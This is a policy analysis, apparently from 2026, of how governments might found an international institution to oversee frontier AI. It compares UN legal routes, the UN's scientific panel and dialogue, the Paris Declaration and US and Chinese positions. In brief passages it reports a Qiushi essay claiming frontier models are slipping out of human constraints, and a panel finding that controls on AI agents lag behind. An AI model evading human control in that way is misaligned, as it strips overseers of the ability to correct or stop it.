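A founding treaty can oblige the states that ratify it to admit inspectors or change their laws. States could make the new organisation a specialised agency of the UN, like the WHO and ICAO, with its own members and budget. Article 57 of the UN Charter covers organisations with wide responsibilities in economic, social, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the UN's Economic and Social Council negotiates an agreement with each agency, and the General Assembly must approve it. The UN can then coordinate the agency's work through consultation and recommendations, but cannot give it orders. Article 59 requires the UN to start negotiations for new agencies where appropriate, so the Assembly could call a founding conference for an AI agency.

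The IAEA has a separate relationship agreement with the UN, dating from November 1957, and is not a specialised agency. It reports to the General Assembly and, where necessary, directly to the Security Council, because its work concerns peace and security as well as energy. This arrangement would probably suit an AI institution with inspectors better than specialised agency status. States could also found the institution first and settle its relationship with the UN later. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, entered into force in April 1997, but the organisation did not sign its relationship agreement with the UN until October 2000.

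How long a treaty takes to enter into force depends heavily on how many states have to ratify it, and which ones. The WHO's constitution needed ratification by 26 UN members and took less than two years, from July 1946 to April 1948. The convention for what is now the International Maritime Organization needed 21 states, including seven with large merchant fleets, and took ten years, from 1948 to 1958. The UN Industrial Development Organization began as a subsidiary organ in 1966. States adopted a constitution in 1979 to turn it into a specialised agency, but 80 states had to ratify it, and the change took until 1985.

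An AI treaty could have a condition like the maritime one, for example that two countries with frontier developers must ratify it before it takes effect. The countries with frontier developers could then delay the treaty for as long as they liked, as they could under a condition modelled on the Montreal Protocol.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how long a ratification requirement can delay a treaty. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature in September 1996. The United States and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified it. Without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, which has since built most of a worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detected all six of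 North Korea's nuclear tests.

This may be the most useful precedent for AI, because a preparatory commission could develop test methods and verification devices while governments were still arguing about whether to accept inspections. The test-ban commission's stations can detect an explosion from another country, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. That limit would matter more for AI, because most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the developer's offices and data centres.

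### An agreement among willing states

Governments that already agree can found the body without waiting for the rest. Sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency this way within the OECD in November 1974, after the oil embargo of October 1973. France did not join until 1992. The founding countries applied the agency's treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, before their parliaments had finished ratifying it.

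The International Renewable Energy Agency is closer to what the Call's supporters might try. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the effort to found it outside the UN. Its statute was signed by 75 states in January 2009 and entered into force in July 2010. The United States signed a few months after the founding conference, and China joined in the following decade. But the agency mostly gives advice and shares knowledge, so joining it is much easier than joining a system of inspections.

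States have also used this route for AI. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation concerned mainly with human rights, negotiated a framework convention on AI between 2022 and 2024, with the United States and other non-members taking part. The convention lets states exempt national security activities and creates a conference of its parties but no inspectorate.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Experts at a meeting they summarise pointed out that no Western country had joined, and described the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Countries can evidently found an organisation quickly, but the speed comes partly from leaving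 out the governments that would have objected.

| Route | Who has to agree | Whom it can bind | Who pays | How long precedents took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | A majority of states voting, or two thirds on important questions | Only the UN itself | UN budget or donors | Environment Programme: June to December 1972, from conference to resolution |
| Specialised agency | States that ratify its treaty, then the UN on the link | States that ratify | Members, mostly through dues | WHO: 1946 to 1948. Maritime organisation: 1948 to 1958 |
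| Treaty organisation with a relationship agreement | States that ratify, then the UN on the link | States that ratify | Members, mostly through dues | IAEA: 1953 to 1957, from proposal to start. Chemical weapons body: 1993 to 1997 |
| Agreement among willing states | The founders | The founders and later members, if it is a treaty | The founders and later members | Energy agency: October 1973 to November 1974, from embargo to signature. Renewable energy agency: January 2009 to July 2010 |

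Unless the table gives another starting point, these periods run from a treaty's adoption or signing to its entry into force, so they leave out most of the negotiation. Negotiating the chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade.

States could combine the routes. The General Assembly could create a small office that convenes governments and publishes advisory standards, while a willing group negotiates a treaty on verification and lets others join later. This would produce something useful within a year or two without waiting for the most reluctant governments. But the office might satisfy many of those governments, and they would then lose interest in the treaty. To reduce that risk, the resolution creating the office could also set a date for a treaty conference.

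### What the UN's advisers recommended in 2024

Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and expertise, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

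The advisers considered an international AI agency but did not recommend founding one at that point. They wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, member states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce. The Call asks states to explore an institution without waiting for that to happen, and its description of recent incidents suggests that the signatories think the risks are already serious enough. But it leaves out the enforcement powers that the advisers listed.

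Their standards exchange would also have been much weaker than an institution that sets standards. It was meant to keep a register of definitions and standards and point out gaps, while existing organisations continued to write the standards.

### The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

World leaders agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The UN General Assembly gave both their mandates in one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits both to civilian uses of AI.

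The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first members over the objection of the United States, by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

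Its task is to analyse existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The first report, which the Panel called preliminary, came out in the summer of 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

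The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. On 22 November the Panel released a brief on building AI capacity, which recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find where the systems fail or are unsafe, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

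The Panel could help an institution choose thresholds, since it can explain which measures of ability are reliable and how fast abilities are rising. It could not easily announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because it works from existing research and the resolution gives it no right to see unreleased models or a developer's internal records. An annual report is also slow for this purpose. If agents' abilities double every four to seven months, they grow three- to eightfold between reports. The briefs and updates could shorten that delay, but only for evidence that developers or outside researchers have already made available.

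### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Dialogue is a yearly conference of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never been part of any discussion on AI. The Dialogue's main strength is this breadth, since the G7 and the Network include only a small fraction of these countries.

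Its main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, which no government had to accept. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Many of the governments whose votes would be needed may therefore be unenthusiastic about an institution that deals only with dangerous frontier models.

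Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Dialogue's work on safety. On the day the Call was launched, they published their own proposals in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They point out that the Panel's scientists and the Dialogue's diplomats work separately, and ask for a formal channel from the Panel to the Dialogue before the next session. They also want the UN to compile a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the Seoul commitments and the G7 code of conduct, and to set up a trust fund so that poorer countries can take part.

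The UN could do all of this without a treaty. A common baseline would come closest to the first of the Call's tasks, but it would remain advice unless governments wrote it into law.

| The Call's task | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Can assess the evidence for a standard, but cannot prescribe one | Can discuss standards, but has no procedure for adopting them |
| Enable verification | Can review research on methods, but has no access to developers | Can exchange experience, but has no inspectors or laboratories |
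| Convene states when thresholds are crossed | Can warn the General Assembly in an update | Meets on a fixed date, whatever AI can do by then |

Governments can already hold an urgent meeting on AI through the UN's main bodies. Under Article 20 of the Charter, the Secretary-General has to call a special session of the General Assembly if a majority of members or the Security Council asks for one. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to peace to the Council's attention. But these procedures lack an agreed threshold for meeting and someone with the evidence to declare it crossed, so a new body that could only call meetings would add little.

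Both mechanisms also run on very little money. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which have to be public. This arrangement may be acceptable for a conference, but a body that checks AI companies should not depend on their donations.

Setting up the Panel and the Dialogue involved no treaty to ratify and no inspectors to train, but more than 21 months still passed between the decision to create them and the first session in Geneva.

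### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, at a summit that Macron hosted. Five of the governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had backed the Call at its launch. The other four were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Macron said in a video message, reported by allAfrica, that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

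The declaration lists the Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation, but does not take up its request for an institution. It comes closest when it recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, that phrase ends a sentence about reporting cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, so the mechanism would presumably help governments and companies share warnings, and might be no more than a secure mailing list.

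The declaration goes into more detail than the Call on standards and testing. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test tools. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training. But national authorities are to set or recognise the safety standards, and developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". An international institution could collect and compare the published results, though the declaration gives it nothing to enforce and no right to ask for what a company has left out.

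Companies signed alongside governments, which they could not have done with a treaty. This allowed diplomats to get promises directly from developers in a few weeks, but the developers can withdraw those promises just as easily. Macron wants to give the text more force by making acceptance of its principles a condition for market access, which each government would have to write into its own law.

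### The Barbados summit

Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the end of the summit, he made the more cautious request that states "begin discussions", which they could do within a year without reaching any agreement.

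The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. It would also include help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. This covers most of what the Call asks of companies and governments. It does not include a meeting when models cross a threshold, and Guterres did not say that a new institution should provide the oversight.

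Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had described the proposal three days earlier as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues. His practical reason for starting with a framework was that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

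Gill's description is hard to reconcile with independent oversight if that means oversight of companies, because without a treaty or a law, an overseer can examine only companies that agree to it. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the overseer would review how countries apply the framework, much as FATF reviews their rules on money laundering. Such reviews would still be useful, especially for governments that have never tested a model, but they would do little about a developer that refused access.

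The summit's organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit issued a *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity*, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, probably referring to the Call for Control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne went further and said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Her statement seems fair for the Call's general concern about control, but much less so for the institution it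 proposes.

Mottley also supported a protection that needs no institution. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it had to be a condition of the sale. A small state could write this into a contract if it had enough bargaining power to get the company to sign. Several Caribbean governments buying together might have enough.

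### Openings in 2027

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that states should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December and said he would urge his successor to take up the control of AI, but the successor is free to set other priorities.

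The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Unlike the first Dialogue's co-chairs, they have a mandate to hold consultations among governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), suggests they use the Panel's work to guide these consultations.

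The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly can also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue and whether to change what they do. Guterres's one-year deadline falls in the same session, which makes it a natural time for the Call's supporters to propose an institution, or at least a group to draft its statute.

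To get that far, Norway and Finland would probably have to circulate a proposal before the spring consultations. It would need to state their preferred legal form, the number of ratifications a treaty would require and what countries without frontier developers would gain. Governments might agree more easily on a request for a preparatory commission than on a finished treaty, since they could pay for the commission's technical work without yet accepting inspections. If the consultations require consensus, however, a single government could keep even that request out of the common text. Supporters could still put a resolution to a vote in the General Assembly, or start with the states that had signed the Call.

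## Whether the United States, China and the leading companies would take part

The states that signed the Call could found an institution among themselves, but very little of what it is meant to oversee would be on their territory. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, and Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download. None of the first twenty countries to sign has a developer at either level. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power that the UN's scientific panel counted in the largest AI supercomputers. The rest is spread across all other countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were not among the first signatories.

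The Netherlands shows the difference in scale. Its fastest computer, Snellius, has 640 of the graphics chips used for AI, and a planned €200 million centre in Groningen would have about 2,500, according to NL Times. Together they would have about 3 per cent as many chips as the 100,000 assumed earlier for one large training run. Commercial data centres in the country may hold more.

The signatories control some things that AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them and has never allowed one to go to China. Norway and the United Arab Emirates have attracted very large data centres. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced one for Narvik, in northern Norway, that was to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. A host government can require the operator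 of such a site to register its chips and admit inspectors, whoever rents the chips. But a developer that disliked the inspections could train its models in Texas instead, and the Netherlands could hardly put pressure on the United States by restricting ASML's exports, because the machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold.

### The United States

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly the day after the Call's launch that the United States would not accept what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone with people who warned about global warming. He also called AI bigger than the industrial revolution and said he would not stifle its growth.

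His administration had taken this position before. In February 2025 it declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised international bodies for burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and for giving Chinese companies too much influence. That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the scientific panel's members.

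Trump still claims power over AI companies for his own government. In the same speech he said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that a few days earlier he had called the existential threat a hoax but claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In September it also reached a self-regulation agreement with company executives, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the executives promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This resembles the Call's first request to companies, but the promise was made to the American government and gives other states no right to see what the auditors find.

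The administration therefore objects mainly to foreign control, which is harder to address by improving the institution's design. Even a weaker institution might look to Trump like the start of a stronger one. He has been more open to international checks on a narrow subject. In his UN speech of September 2025, he proposed an AI system to help verify that states comply with the ban on biological weapons. The proposal did not include inspecting AI itself, but it shows that he can accept verification when the aim is specific enough.

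American policy has also changed with the president. Under Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024, and hosted the first meeting of the Network of safety institutes. The next president takes office in January 2029, and founding a treaty organisation can easily take that long, so its founders should probably design it to work under more than one American administration.

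### China

China backed a similar idea almost three years before the Call. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN framework on establishing an international institution to govern AI, and favours testing systems according to their level of risk. Opposition to the idea therefore does not explain why China has not signed the Call. China may have been reluctant to join a text written by European governments, or to support oversight by countries that help to keep advanced chips from it. Its 2023 initiative objects to technological monopolies and to exclusive groups of states.

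China also has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, agreed in July to found. The Chinese government wants to base it in Shanghai and presented it as a way to align governance rules and technical standards and to help developing countries use AI. These aims overlap with the Call's first task, and the project offers more practical help than the Call does, but it has no plan for inspecting frontier developers. If both organisations go ahead, China's could end up writing standards without the American companies, and the Call's without the Chinese ones.

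Official Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay says there are signs that frontier models are already slipping out of human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but party officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership considers important, so the essay makes it easier for them to argue for cooperation on loss of control.

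Verification would be the hardest task for China to accept. A register of chips would show rivals how far behind it is in computing power, and perhaps which chips it had obtained despite American export controls. Supporting a UN institution in general terms is easy for China, but it would become harder if somebody proposed sending inspectors to Chinese data centres. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several research institutes, could take part in joint tests, but it is not a member of the Network.

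### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have been discussing AI directly since May 2024, when their officials met in Geneva. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, AI came up again in trade talks. On the day the Call appeared, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid" exchanges on AI during economic consultations.

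During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House says the dialogue is on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council says it is on AI. The two governments' statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise almost identical. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts valued the working groups it created.

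On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

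Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle what it means. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the promise on nuclear weapons. Neither promise includes a way to verify that it is kept.

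At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that same day, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump seems willing to discuss matters with China that he refuses to discuss with 192 other states. The talks are also easy to disrupt. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say those limits are among the strains on the new goodwill.

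An exchange of testing methods could be a first step towards the common standards the Call proposes, and the alert channel goes a small way towards convening states. There is no verification yet. The talks could make an international institution seem unnecessary to both powers, but a channel between two rivals can also expand to include other states. The United States and the Soviet Union opened risk reduction centres in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches, and the centres later carried messages under European arms control agreements with dozens of states. If the AI channel works, other governments could ask to receive its alerts, starting with those whose systems an incident has affected.

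### The British plan for the G20

The United Kingdom has not signed the Call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reported. The G20 is made up of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States, China and five of the first twenty countries behind the Call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

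The British government has brought the United States and China together on this subject before. Both signed the declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the EU. Britain also has the best-known public testing institute. Not having signed the Call may even help Burnham, because Trump rejected the scheme and could see a signatory as a party to it. But Beijing may doubt that Britain is neutral, because Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the February 2025 Paris summit statement, which China signed.

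At a London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders turned a small forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. The board has no founding treaty and its decisions are not legally binding, but its members, including the United States and China, agree on standards for banks and submit to reviews by one another. A similar board for AI could do the Call's first task and some of the second. It could also hold urgent meetings of regulators, who would need less notice than ministers.

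In 2009, however, every member was losing money and wanted the others to act. The G20 decides by consensus, so the American government could keep even a mild text out of the final statement. Burnham has the advantage of choosing the agenda for a year. The United States holds the G20 presidency until his year begins, and Trump and Xi plan to meet once more at the G20 summit in Florida.

### What countries without frontier developers want

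Many governments worry as much about losing access to AI as about losing control of it. Dutch members of parliament asked their government whether European users had lost Anthropic's models in June purely because of an American decision, with no European say and no right of appeal. Aerdts (2026), the responsible state secretary, answered yes and added that all users had lost access. Four days after the models were withdrawn, Klos and Dassen (2026) had asked the government in a motion to lead European partners in improving the conditions for building frontier models, including computing power, research and talent. The Dutch government also signed the Call. It can pursue both policies, but money and engineers used to help Europe catch up are not available for testing other developers' models.

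Poorer countries want help building AI capacity more than they want restrictions. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building that capacity, which more than 140 countries sponsored, including the United States. Governments also put capacity first in the consultations before the UN's Dialogue in Geneva. Some want rules as well. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, speaking just before Trump in September, called for regulation of large technology companies and warned against technology without transparency or ethical limits, Xinhua reported.

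The Call does not mention computing power, but the new institution could arrange some for its members at fairly low cost. A developer that set aside 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster would give members' researchers 1,000 chips, more than the Dutch national supercomputer, Snellius, has. The institution could also offer training for testers and early warnings of security flaws. China's organisation will compete for the same members.

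### What the companies and scientists have asked for

In a June 2026 post by Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI called for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* treats Anthropic as having asked for the same thing a week earlier, but it quotes Anthropic only as saying that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible. OpenAI's organisation would do more than the Call's. States that only meet when a threshold is crossed could discuss a slowdown, but they would still need a way to make every developer follow it.

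The staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, and more than 1,200 employees had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. This is close to enabling verification, since a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too. But their request depends on the US government, which has since rejected international control more firmly than any other government.

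On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, France organised a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Altman, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what they asked for.

| Speaker | Set standards | Enable verification | Convene states |
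|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and assessing risks | Companies should have strong evidence of safety before they build a system | Fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing threats |
| Amodei | Global standards for testing misuse and loss of control | Systems that let states assess models and verify commitments | Notification of incidents that affect global security |
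| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A shared reporting mechanism |
| Delangue | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosure | Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | No specific request |

All four wanted common standards of some kind, and Amodei came closest to the Call's second task. In Xinhua's account, nobody asked states to meet when a model reaches a certain ability. The last column covers incidents, which governments can notice more easily than a model's abilities and can discuss without agreeing on a threshold. Altman did not repeat his request for an organisation there either, perhaps because Trump had dismissed the idea the day before.

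Amodei also proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban may be the request most likely to succeed in Washington, given Trump's earlier interest in the subject. Bengio said that no single country could contain the risks. Delangue, by contrast, sees the greatest danger in unequal access to powerful AI and wants more open-source tools. An institution that restricted open models would probably lose his support and that of many countries that depend on them.

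The companies do not speak for the whole industry. Jensen Huang, who leads Nvidia, called Amodei's fears overblown, and a register of chips would depend on Nvidia's sales records. According to Roytburg, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were invited to make statements to the Council, but Xinhua's account lists no Chinese company among the speakers. It is also easier for a company to ask for an international body that may take ten years to found than to accept a national law next year. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public, which gives their investors a reason to resist delays.

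American companies that want to take part may also need their government's permission. If the Commerce Department extended June's restrictions on foreign nationals to models still being tested, Anthropic could not legally show an unreleased model to an international team. The companies could still sign declarations, as several did in Paris, and help write test methods.

### Whether to start without the two main powers

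Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the United States and China should begin, because only they had the talent and computing power to train the most sophisticated models, and that a wider international order could follow. James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, made a related argument for inviting China to Bletchley Park, saying that Britain could not protect its people from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading AI nations. On this view, an institution of only Nordic, European and other willing states could not enter the laboratories it discussed. It might even do harm if governments wrongly believed that someone was checking frontier models.

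Trager and colleagues would instead start with a group of willing states and let others join, although their plan needs at least a few major players. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries five days before she signed the Call, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, the institute's head, Aguirre (2026), asks every country to introduce licences and liability now, without waiting for others, and to keep out of its market any company that fails basic safety requirements.

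The history of other agreements supports parts of both arguments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France and China, which both joined in 1992, so a system of inspections can attract major powers that stayed out for more than twenty years. But the United States and the Soviet Union belonged from the start. Similarly, the G7 countries that founded FATF were home to the banks that everyone else needed. Both the United States and China joined the International Renewable Energy Agency, but it required far less of its members.

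The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a better precedent for a demanding agreement led by smaller states. Canada and Norway were among the governments behind it, and more than 160 states joined, but the United States, China and Russia never did. The treaty still helped make landmines disreputable, and legal trade in them almost disappeared. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided it was too dangerous to go without a weapon that Russia kept. Estonia, Finland and Latvia, all among the first countries behind the Call, left the treaty around the turn of 2026. A limit on frontier AI that bound only its signatories could fail in the same way if they came to see the models of powers outside the agreement as a military threat.

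Standards and tests carry much less of this risk, because a country does not give up a weapon by testing a model. Companies may also accept them when their government does not. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU's code of practice, despite American criticism of European regulation. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer had signed. But the EU had a large market and a binding law to back its code, and the proposed institution's first signatories would have to rely heavily on the European Commission for both.

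A coalition could therefore begin the Call's first task now, test open-weight models and inspect data centres in its own countries. Norway has chosen frontier AI safety as its main subject for 2027, when it will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight countries in that group were among the Call's first signatories, so those six could agree on a common way to report incidents without much negotiation. The coalition would need the companies' consent to test unreleased models, and probably the US government's as well. A meeting called because an American model had crossed a threshold would be of limited use without American officials, who could decide what happened to the model.

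The founders can make it easier for the United States and China to join later. Besides reserving board seats for the technical leaders, as the IAEA does, they could invite American and Chinese testers to technical meetings before their governments join. They could also use test methods that the two powers have agreed on in their own talks. But every rule would then have to be acceptable to governments that have not yet promised anything, and the first members might spend years weakening their standards for a country that never joins. The founders could set a date to review the arrangement, perhaps three years after the start, and stop making those concessions if neither power had joined.
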